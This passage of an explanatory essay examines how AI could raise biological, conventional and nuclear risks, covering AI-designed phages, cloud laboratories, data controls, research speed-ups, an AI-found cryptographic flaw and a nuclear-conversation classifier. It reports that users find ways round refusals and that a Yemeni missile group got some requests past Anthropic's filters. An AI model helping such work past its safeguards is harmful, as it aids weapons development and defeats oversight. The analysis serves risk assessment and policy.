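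The researchers chose a phage called ΦX174, which has only 11 genes and which biologists have studied for almost a century. According to The New York Times (2026), the AI model generated 700,000 candidates. The researchers selected the most promising and made 285 of them, of which 16 produced working viruses. That is a success rate of about 6%, but they made only about one in every 2,500 candidates, and the rate would probably have been much lower without their selection.

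The 16 phages were the ones that worked, though Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) calls them exceptional. Some did multiply faster than ΦX174, and a mixture of all 16 quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. This matters for medicine because bacteria are less likely to develop resistance to several phages at once.

The study's results are far from a threat to people. The new phages closely resemble natural ones and rely on the same biology. The model's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, and similar viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. A virus that could cause a pandemic would have to survive the human immune system and spread from person to person, and the study tested neither ability. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, explain that such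 traits are hard to predict from genetic information alone because cells and organisms are so complex.

Even so, the study showed that a model can write a complete, working genome, which removes one reason to doubt that AI could raise the ceiling. Nobody yet knows whether the method would succeed as often with other groups of viruses. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the decision to leave out human viruses but warned that other developers might be less careful. Hanke also told *The New York Times* that scientists have no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus that exists only as a computer-generated design.

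Brian Hie, the Stanford engineer who created Evo 2, has made it free for anyone to download. Hie accepts that someone could misuse a modified version, but argues that natural pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs and that tools like Evo 2 will help people defend against both. The comparison with natural pathogens is a good argument about present risks but is less reassuring about the future, because the worry is that design models could eventually produce something worse than nature has.

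### Robots and remote laboratories

The phage study also shows that laboratory work limits this research. A computer can easily write thousands more genomes, but researchers have to make and test each one physically, and Hie says that making DNA is still expensive. The team therefore needed a good way to choose which genomes to make.

Automation can speed up the physical work of research. In an automated laboratory, robots measure liquids, move samples and record results. A "self-driving" laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment. The most capable ones automate nearly the whole scientific method, from forming a hypothesis to revising it, according to *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review in *Royal Society Open Science*. Some companies run cloud laboratories, where customers pay a subscription and control experiments remotely.

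OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory to find a cheaper way to produce proteins without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, more than most human teams could prepare by hand, and reduced the cost of production by 40%.

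Such a system could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge in a way that a chatbot can't. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to supply much of the undocumented advice an experienced colleague could give, but very little of the physical skill of handling a pipette. Robots can supply that skill. The Active Site trial, in which novices did everything by hand, therefore can't show what novices might achieve with an automated laboratory. Automation could also help states and organised groups. According to Sandbrink, the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and automation might let a smaller team do the same work.

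Automated laboratories still need skilled labour. Engineers have to set up the machines, turn each procedure into exact instructions and deal with faults. A cloud laboratory's customers avoid most of this work, but the company's staff can see what they order. Automation also helps little with an unusual procedure done only once, because preparing the robots may take longer than doing the work by hand.

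The Ginkgo project suited robots well because it involved thousands of small, similar tests that each gave a measurable result. Much of biology is slower and harder to measure. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that mathematicians can check an idea by computation alone, whereas biologists need experiments that take time and money. Robots can run many tests side by side, but they can't make cells grow much faster or shorten an animal study that must last months. It is also much harder to measure how an organism behaves in a living body than how much protein a mixture produces.

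Simulations can't establish how well AI would cope with these difficulties. In the laboratory automation test that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms and work out how to check the results. The whole test was simulated, so it measured planning without the spills, contamination and broken equipment of a real laboratory.

Faster laboratory work could also cause more accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, draws attention to hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous materials but lack safety expertise.

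### How many tools could be misused

The number of biological AI tools is growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives figures from two studies of biological AI tools. In one, researchers judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools had both high misuse potential and fully open source code. In the other study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

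The first study's figure covers only the most capable biological AI tools, so it does not mean that a quarter of all such tools are dangerous. The researchers also counted accessibility as part of misuse potential, which helps explain why so many of the tools they rated as risky were open. The 3% figure is harder to interpret because many biological tools may not need safeguards. For example, a program that counts cells in a microscope image can do little harm. It would be more useful to know how many of the high-risk tools have safeguards.

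Researchers from several universities complain that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The researchers say that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate this.

### The debate over training data

Design models are difficult to control after release. They are usually smaller than leading chatbots and easier to train, share and alter, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Keeping a model private may not help for long. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 appeared within six months, with comparable abilities, and needed a quarter of the computing power.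 Some researchers therefore want to control the data that models learn from.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) made the main proposal for data controls. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea after the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering.

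The proposal sorts data about pathogens into five levels, according to how much they could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions, and controls become stricter with each level above it. Researchers who need the most sensitive data would work inside a secure computing system, and only results that had passed a check could leave it. Medical researchers already use some patient records in this way. The controls would cover newly created data, because nobody can recall data already on the internet.

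There is some evidence that the choice of training data affects what a model can do. In the companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues describe two models whose developers left out data on certain viruses, and both did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Euronews (2026) reports that the Evo 2 team left out such data voluntarily, partly to prevent the model's use for biological weapons. But developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky and have to guess, according to Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The AI Security Institute found that leaving data out of protein models was effective and selective, but that the protection might not last.

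The National Academies had already set out the main objection in 2025. Researchers can't easily tell which parts of a dataset give a model a particular ability, so they can't remove just the dangerous parts. They would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would also remove useful abilities. For example, data that help a model predict whether a virus will become more harmful may also help it confirm that a virus used in a vaccine is safe. The National Academies concluded that broad restrictions would probably hinder research and would be impractical.

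Bloomfield and colleagues avoid part of this problem by restricting access to the data instead of removing them, so approved researchers could still train models on them. Their answer to how to decide which data are dangerous is weaker. They base their levels on the assumption that a model gains an ability mostly from data closely related to that ability, but they acknowledge that some models already gain abilities from more ordinary data. If this is common, controls on a small amount of sensitive data will achieve much less, and they accept that they would then have to revise the proposal.

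*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the proposal to restrict data with an NTI plan from January 2026 that would instead limit who can use the riskiest tools. The NTI plan would leave the data open to all researchers, but it depends on developers agreeing not to release those tools freely. Lu and Lewis worry that debate about restrictions can distract governments from the benefits of biological AI. They want public investment in neglected areas, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases, alongside measures against misuse.

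Delay would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), which is otherwise favorable to the proposal, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Vaccine developers were choosing their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research on how the virus behaved might have fallen under the stricter controls. Bloomfield and colleagues would let an expert panel lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 the panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption for new outbreaks would avoid the delay but leave data about a dangerous new virus open to everyone.

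## Faster science and the time left for defences

Safeguards on chatbots, design models and data can at best withhold particular kinds of help from people who might misuse it. Some researchers argue that AI would make biology more dangerous even if those safeguards worked perfectly. An AI system that helped only honest scientists would still add to biological knowledge, which others could later use to do harm.

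### Risk without a harmful request

Dickens (2026), in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, applies this argument to pathogens that could wipe out humanity. Dickens would rather have AI refuse dangerous requests than accept them, but points out that users find ways round refusals and that at least one developer will probably have weaker safeguards than the leader. Even if every developer's safeguards worked, faster science would remain the bigger problem. In Dickens's view, a malicious scientist in 2026 who had mastered everything biologists know still could not make such a pathogen, because the science does not exist yet. Humanity would probably acquire it within a hundred years without AI. If AI helps honest researchers make a century of progress in ten years, the scientist could have the necessary knowledge by 2036 without asking an AI for help.

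The argument assumes that nobody can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. The mathematician John von Neumann held this view in a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He wrote that the parts of science are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful ones. He thought that governments that tried to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for "perhaps half a decade".

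The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care. When physicists discovered fission, they did not know that a bomb would require materials that were very hard to produce. If common materials had been enough, he argues, no government could have kept the secret for long.

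Bostrom's hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless societies develop far stronger policing and global governance than they have now. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

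Faster research brings discoveries sooner, but it doesn't change which ones are dangerous. If a catastrophic discovery is possible, slower research would eventually reach it too. Dickens concedes that the world of 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than the world of 2126 without it. The case against speed therefore depends on how people use the time between discoveries to notice dangers, agree on rules and build defences.

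Critics reply that AI should speed up that work as well. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 catalogue of arguments and objections, includes this reply and adds that many other technologies speed up research, so it isn't clear that AI is worse. A commenter on Dickens's essay makes a similar point about the internet, saying that it also made dangerous knowledge easier to find, yet few people would have wanted to ban it in 1995. The comparison is fair if AI speeds up science about as much as the internet did, but Dickens is imagining much faster progress.

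### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate how much AI could speed up science. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's effort. Allowing for both, Forethought calculates that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to make as much progress in that time as a century would bring at recent rates. Effort would have to almost double every year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

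Forethought estimates that AI research effort, which combines the number of AI systems and their ability, was growing at least 25-fold a year. Its conservative scenario assumes growth of only fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, Forethought raises the required growth from about 600-fold to 10,000-fold, but the projected growth is still about a thousand times larger.

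However, a vast increase in thinking may achieve little in fields that depend on slow experiments. Forethought answers that a century of progress could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulation, even if medicine did not advance. That answer supports its claim about science as a whole but weakens the argument about pathogens, because a century of progress in mathematics would not move biology forward by a century. But Forethought also expects AI to improve biology directly, by designing better experiments, reusing old data and simulating some of what researchers now test by hand.

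Forethought worries more about uneven acceleration than about speed itself, because people and institutions can't speed up much. If everything sped up equally, including elections, negotiations and human thought, the same history would happen faster. At ten times the pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test would shrink to about eight months. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

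### How a defence can fall behind

Suppose a dangerous discovery is 20 years of research away. The defence against it needs 15 years of research, then 5 years to build, test, manufacture and distribute. Without AI, both arrive in year 20.

Now suppose AI makes research ten times faster but doesn't speed up building. The danger arrives in year 2. The defence needs a year and a half of research and the same 5 years of building, so it arrives in year 6.5. People are exposed for four and a half years, even though AI sped up research on the defence just as much as research on the danger. Other assumptions give different results:

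| Assumption | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Year 20 | Year 20 | No gap |
| Research 2 times faster | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | Defence 2.5 years late |
| Research 10 times faster | Year 2 | Year 6.5 | Defence 4.5 years late |
| Research 10 times faster, building 2 times faster | Year 2 | Year 4 | Defence 2 years late |
| Research and building both 10 times faster | Year 2 | Year 2 | No gap |
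| Research 10 times faster, but 5 of the danger's 20 years are laboratory work that AI can't speed up | Year 6.5 | Year 6.5 | No gap |
| Defensive research 10 times faster, dangerous research 3 times faster | Year 6.7 | Year 6.5 | Defence just in time |

The gap comes entirely from the five years of building, so it can't exceed five years however fast research becomes. Doubling the speed of research is enough to open a gap of 2.5 years. A moderate slowdown from much higher speeds therefore narrows the gap only a little. If research ran five times faster instead of ten, the gap would shrink from 4.5 years to 4, but the danger would arrive in year 4 instead of year 2, giving people twice as long to prepare.

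A defence that is well ahead today can lose its lead if AI speeds up research. If the defence needed only 5 years of research and 5 of building, it would be ready in year 10 without AI, a decade before the danger. With research ten times faster, building would still take 5 years, so the defence would be ready in year 5.5, three and a half years after the danger.

Faster research can also help the defender if the danger requires more work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose the defence needs only research, which would take 25 years, while the danger needs 15 years of research and 5 of laboratory work. Without AI, the defence would come five years too late. If AI made research ten times faster but left the laboratory work at its usual pace, the defence would come four years early.

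The example is heavily simplified. Nobody knows these dates in advance, and a gap leads to disaster only if someone misuses the discovery or has an accident with it before the defence is ready. A real decade of rapid progress might also bring several dangers at once, and the same officials, factories and experts would have to deal with all of them.

### Where research has sped up so far

The clearest acceleration in 2026 has been in mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that, within a few months, OpenAI researchers used GPT to resolve the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, and Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. AI solved harder problems later in the year, including one with a million-dollar prize. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical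 subjects will speed up first because computers can check proofs easily, and that other sciences will follow only as they find quicker ways to test results.

Scientists in general report much smaller gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the survey that Hall described, found that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 40 hours, that is like working about 1.2 times as fast, far less than ten times. According to Hall, 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's work, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

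About 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. While 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about a quarter said it had shrunk. The participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, so the gains among all scientists could be smaller still.

Records of how scientists use AI also suggest that it has changed desk work most. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but these respondents had signed up for an AI service, and their expectations are weaker evidence than their results so far.

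For now, the premise of a tenfold speed-up fits parts of mathematics but not experimental biology. This is somewhat reassuring, because slow laboratory work delays dangerous discoveries as well as defences. But defences take longer, because a vaccine still needs testing and manufacture after the research is done. AI could shorten some of that work, for example by finding suitable patients for clinical trials more quickly. Progress in biology could also speed up suddenly if robots make experiments much cheaper, because biologists could then quickly test many ideas from their growing backlog.

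### Why computer security may differ from biology

The offence–defence balance depends on timing, how much a defender has to protect, what protection costs and how quickly it can reach everyone. Dickens considers the balance irrelevant to the argument about extinction, because advancing knowledge raises humanity's ability to make a pathogen that could cause extinction from roughly zero to above zero, whether or not defence is easier. This is true of the ability, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how well protected people are once the ability exists. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when a dangerous technology appears and closes when people can afford to stop it from causing unacceptable damage.

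Defenders have some advantages in computer security. Developers can search their own software with the same AI model an attacker would use, and they can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. Another commenter on Dickens's essay argues that if developers get a powerful model even slightly before attackers do, they can repair every flaw it can find.

The HAWK case shows how well this can work. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is genuine, designed to withstand future quantum computers. After two years of expert review, the US standards agency, NIST, chose it on 14 May 2026 as one of nine candidates for the third round of its selection process (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

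Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million for the smallest version of HAWK, which the designers had provided as a test target. The full-sized versions remained impractical to break but were far weaker than their designers had believed.

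Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Larger keys would have restored its security but, as The Hacker News (2026) reports, would have made it uncompetitive with other schemes. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to replace and, in the terms of the invented example, almost no defence to build.

The outcome also depended on who found the flaw and when. A criminal group with the same model would not have warned the designers. If HAWK had already been in wide use, engineers would have had to replace it in many products. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the timing ideal, because the world is moving to quantum-resistant cryptography and experts are still choosing the standards. Anthropic says researchers need to work out what to do if a model breaks a system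 that people already rely on.

The attack on HAWK is weaker evidence that AI greatly speeds up discovery. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already done much of the work, and Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. The AI may therefore have brought the discovery forward only a little, although searching is easier for someone who knows there is something to find. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. If many other systems have flaws of this kind, AI could find a large number of them without being especially original.

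Even in computer security, people can become the slowest part of the process. In the same project, Claude took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic also says that models now find software bugs faster than people can sort, confirm and fix them. Defenders with a long repair backlog lose much of the advantage of finding the flaws first.

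Defence is harder in biology than in computer security because identifying a dangerous pathogen doesn't provide a cure, and immune systems can't be updated remotely like software. Manufacturers have to make a vaccine dose by dose, and people have to agree to take it. A third commenter on Dickens's essay sees good theoretical reasons to expect defence to win in most of computer security, except where attackers trick people, but sees none in biology. The commenter adds that the United States is less ready for a pandemic than before COVID-19, because public trust and health budgets have fallen. AI can't easily speed up the recovery of either.

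Some protections, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, work against many pathogens, so governments can prepare them before anyone knows what the next threat will be. This gives defenders an important advantage. The balance between attack and defence in biology may therefore depend more on how much protection is already in place than on how quickly scientists can respond.

### Steering research towards protection

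Bostrom proposes a principle of "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He gives better monitoring of disease outbreaks as an example of research to speed up. Even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, the order still matters. Ideally the protection comes before the danger, but if it can't, a shorter gap between them leaves less time for something to go wrong.

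To follow this principle, funders and researchers need some idea of where a line of research will lead. Bostrom adapts his urn to allow for this by giving the balls different textures, which offer clues to their colours. He also imagines elastic bands between some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. Dickens thinks biology has too many such connections for anyone to advance the field without also learning about the dangerous parts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that countries and companies may not coordinate well enough to delay anything.

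These objections weaken the case for a permanent separation more than for a temporary one. Von Neumann thought secrecy might last half a decade, just long enough to cover the gap of four and a half years in the invented example. But faster research would also help other people rediscover the secret. At ten times the speed, five years of independent work could take six months. Bostrom accepts that changing the order of inventions won't solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

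People can speed up work on defences without the agreement they would need to slow dangerous research. One reply to Dickens argues that developers and governments can direct AI towards monitoring biological hazards and anticipating new technologies, as well as choosing whether to accelerate it. This could allow much more time to prepare, though it might not remove the danger. Dickens doubts that anything short of near-total control over science would make rapid progress in biology safe, and claims that the futures with the least biological risk are those with the most risk of AI takeover.

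Early warning helps because it lets people start building defences sooner. Dickens fears that rapid progress will shorten the time between experts foreseeing a dangerous technology and almost anyone being able to make it. In the invented example, even if builders started today and worked alongside the researchers, they would finish in year 5, three years after the danger arrived. To finish in time, they would have to start three years before the acceleration began.

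Forethought similarly distinguishes work that can wait from work that can't. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, searching for them by hand today has limited value. Treaties, new institutions and staff training take years even with excellent advice, so governments should start on them early. By the same reasoning, money for biological defence may do more good now if spent on factories, equipment and monitoring than on research that AI could later do quickly.

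Forethought also considers slowing AI progress at its fastest point, for example by requiring safety tests before release. In the economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), slower adoption of a risky technology can be worthwhile because people learn more about its harms and have time to develop remedies. The model also allows for harms becoming harder to fix once a technology is widely used. In the invented example, halving the speed of research would give people two more years before the danger arrived, but the defence would still be four years late unless they used those years to build it.

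## Nuclear weapons, conventional arms and undiscovered physics

Faster research helps an attacker most when knowledge is the main thing they lack. That may be roughly true in biology, but it isn't true of nuclear weapons. Their basic physics has been public since the 1940s, yet only nine states have them.

### Why a nuclear weapon takes more than knowledge

The largest barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, uranium or plutonium in a form that doesn't occur in nature. The plants that produce it are expensive and hard to hide. A non-state group would almost certainly have to steal the material or get it from a government.

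Governments also keep the details of weapon design secret, but secrecy is probably the weaker barrier. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory found credible, although they had neither the nuclear material nor a factory to build it.

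International inspectors can monitor nuclear programmes because nuclear material can be counted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their nuclear material has gone missing. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material actually there, and use cameras and seals to find out whether anyone has moved it between visits. Exporting countries also control sales of important equipment. These measures did not stop Iraq from hiding a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, or North Korea from leaving the treaty and testing a bomb in 2006. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors, and inspectors would find it much harder to keep track of biological material because organisms multiply.

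For most people, a chatbot that explains nuclear physics removes only a small part of the barrier to building a nuclear weapon. It could matter more to a state that already has fissile material, or the plants to make it, but is short of engineers.

### What developers and governments have said

AI companies have mostly accepted this reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) notes that the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified, and that the physical barriers are large. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and describes its two higher levels of risk in terms of those threats. The framework adds that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting.

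The Frontier Model Forum avoided the secrecy around weapon design by asking about civilian nuclear sites instead. In 2025 it held workshops with AI and nuclear experts, who considered the most serious outcomes to be theft of material usable in a weapon and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. Nuclear operators have long shared a good deal of information about their work with the public. This was less risky when people had to request the information and piece it together by hand, but an AI system can gather and combine it quickly.

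Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, with the strictest around the most sensitive material, so an attacker who learned more would still have to get past them. The Forum therefore suggests that strengthening security at the sites may do more good than testing AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. VCDNP, the Vienna non-proliferation centre that helped run the workshops, concluded that most of the responsibility would fall on the people who protect nuclear sites. Although this conclusion suits AI companies, it follows from the fact that the barrier to an attack is the protection at the sites.

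In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic to assess its models. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the original aim as finding safe ways to use Claude in top secret environments. The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning.

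NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's models in a secure setting, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's employees could legally see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because the agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It flagged 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

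Those figures imply that only about a quarter of the test prompts were harmless. If there were 100 harmless prompts, zero false alarms would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem in real use, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear physics is building a bomb. If ten conversations in a million were dangerous, a classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct flags.

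The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began using it. It flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system recognised as harmless when reviewing several together. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. So the tool seems useful as a first filter, but the published results don't show how many dangerous conversations it misses among real users.

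They also don't show how much AI would help someone make a nuclear weapon. A nuclear equivalent of the uplift trials in biology would need experts with classified knowledge to judge the answers, and governments would probably keep the results secret. The public case for a low nuclear risk therefore depends much more on the scarcity of fissile material than on tests of AI models.

### Six cases of AI in weapons work

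There is direct evidence that people have used AI to develop conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six operations that the company discovered and banned. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group in Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two longer-range missiles. It used several copies of Claude in place of a team of software engineers, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and the test apparently failed, because within hours its members asked Claude to help explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon in service.

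A small team in Russia, which Anthropic believes was freelance, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. The team intended the drones to be able to choose targets and attack without a human decision. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. The team used most of its accounts only for ordinary commercial work.

Two of the Chinese cases also involved software for weapons. One person used Claude to draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had it play a hostile reviewer after each draft. Another went through 12 versions of a program for planning how to jam radar and suppress air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to targets in Taiwan.

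In the remaining two cases, people used Claude for office work that supports weapons programmes. A procurement manager in Moscow looked for suppliers and drafted documents to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager told a superior in writing that the aim was to evade European trade controls. A defence intelligence writer in China gathered public information about a foreign directed-energy weapon and the companies that supply its parts.

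According to Anthropic, the people in the four software cases already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude mostly did work that they would otherwise have hired engineers to do or done more slowly themselves, and nothing in the report suggests that it invented a weapon they could not have imagined. This is closest to giving experts stronger tools, but the gain was in labour and speed. With such help, a small armed group could attempt a project that once needed a much larger staff, and a state could run more projects at once.

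The failed test in Yemen shows that AI did not remove the need to build rockets and launch them to find out whether they work. Software can be ready in days, and faster analysis of a failure helps, but the group still needs another rocket for the next test.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can only see how people use its own models. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how far the same teams would have got with another company's model or with more engineers. The bans may not have stopped the work, because the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude, and one of the Chinese users had a separate model on a private network.

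Anthropic also tested its models on similar work, using simulated drones. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that the strongest models could write working software for the easier tasks but failed at most of the hardest. Open-weight models lagged behind, though the company warns against treating the gap as a safeguard. Like the biology benchmarks, these tests measured what models can do alone, not uplift. They also involved no real hardware, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to keep limiting many of the people who might misuse AI in this way.

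The evidence of intent is stronger for conventional weapons than for biology. The same misuse report describes five biological cases, but the people in them were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm. The missile and drone teams left little doubt about what they were making. Evidence about the size of AI's effect is weaker, because biology has controlled trials and conventional weapons have only case reports. The likely harm is also smaller, because a more accurate rocket can kill many people but can't reproduce and spread as a pathogen can.

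### How AI could help inspectors

The procurement case matters for nuclear weapons too, because export controls help keep states from getting the equipment to make them. Anthropic found the case especially hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary business. Customs officers and inspectors face the same difficulty. An AI system that compared large numbers of trade records might find a pattern that is not visible in any single document.

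Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered secret weapons programmes by studying recovered hardware and public sources. AI companies can now see some of this work while it is under way, as Anthropic did, and can pass on what they learn. They can no longer do this once a programme switches to a model it runs on its own computers.

AI could also help the IAEA sort satellite images and the many hours of footage from its cameras. False alarms would be as much of a problem as they are for the nuclear classifier, because the great majority of what inspectors look at is innocent. A government might also reject an accusation based on software it couldn't examine. Inspectors would still have to visit the site and find physical evidence, so AI would be more useful for deciding where to look than for proving that a state had cheated.

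### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Some people worry that AI could help uncover an unknown danger in physics. The philosopher Toby Ord has guessed that unforeseen technologies have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, but no data can confirm this figure. Physicists have, though, asked a few times whether their own experiments might destroy the world.

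In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about the design of the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. If the reaction kept itself going, it would burn up the entire atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague completed a fuller analysis in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded.

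*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, judges that this analysis fairly definitively ruled out the danger. The analysis itself was slightly less definitive. It left a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than assumed, and it recommended further work because good experimental data were lacking.

A 1959 magazine article reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. It put the calculated chance slightly below that. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, but he doubts that the article misrepresented Compton, who would surely have wanted to correct it if it had. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million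 risk is equivalent to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the loss of all future generations, and a few people trying to win a war would have accepted it on behalf of everyone.

### The safety of particle colliders

The question returned in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was about to start up in New York State. Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light to study what the particles are made of. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), critics feared that RHIC might create a black hole, a possibility the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed as not credible. Another fear concerned "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. A third possibility was that a collision might trigger a change in empty space that would spread outwards at the speed of light. People raised similar concerns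 about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva.

The main reply to concerns about collider safety is based on cosmic rays, natural particles that strike the Earth from space, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, without destroying either.

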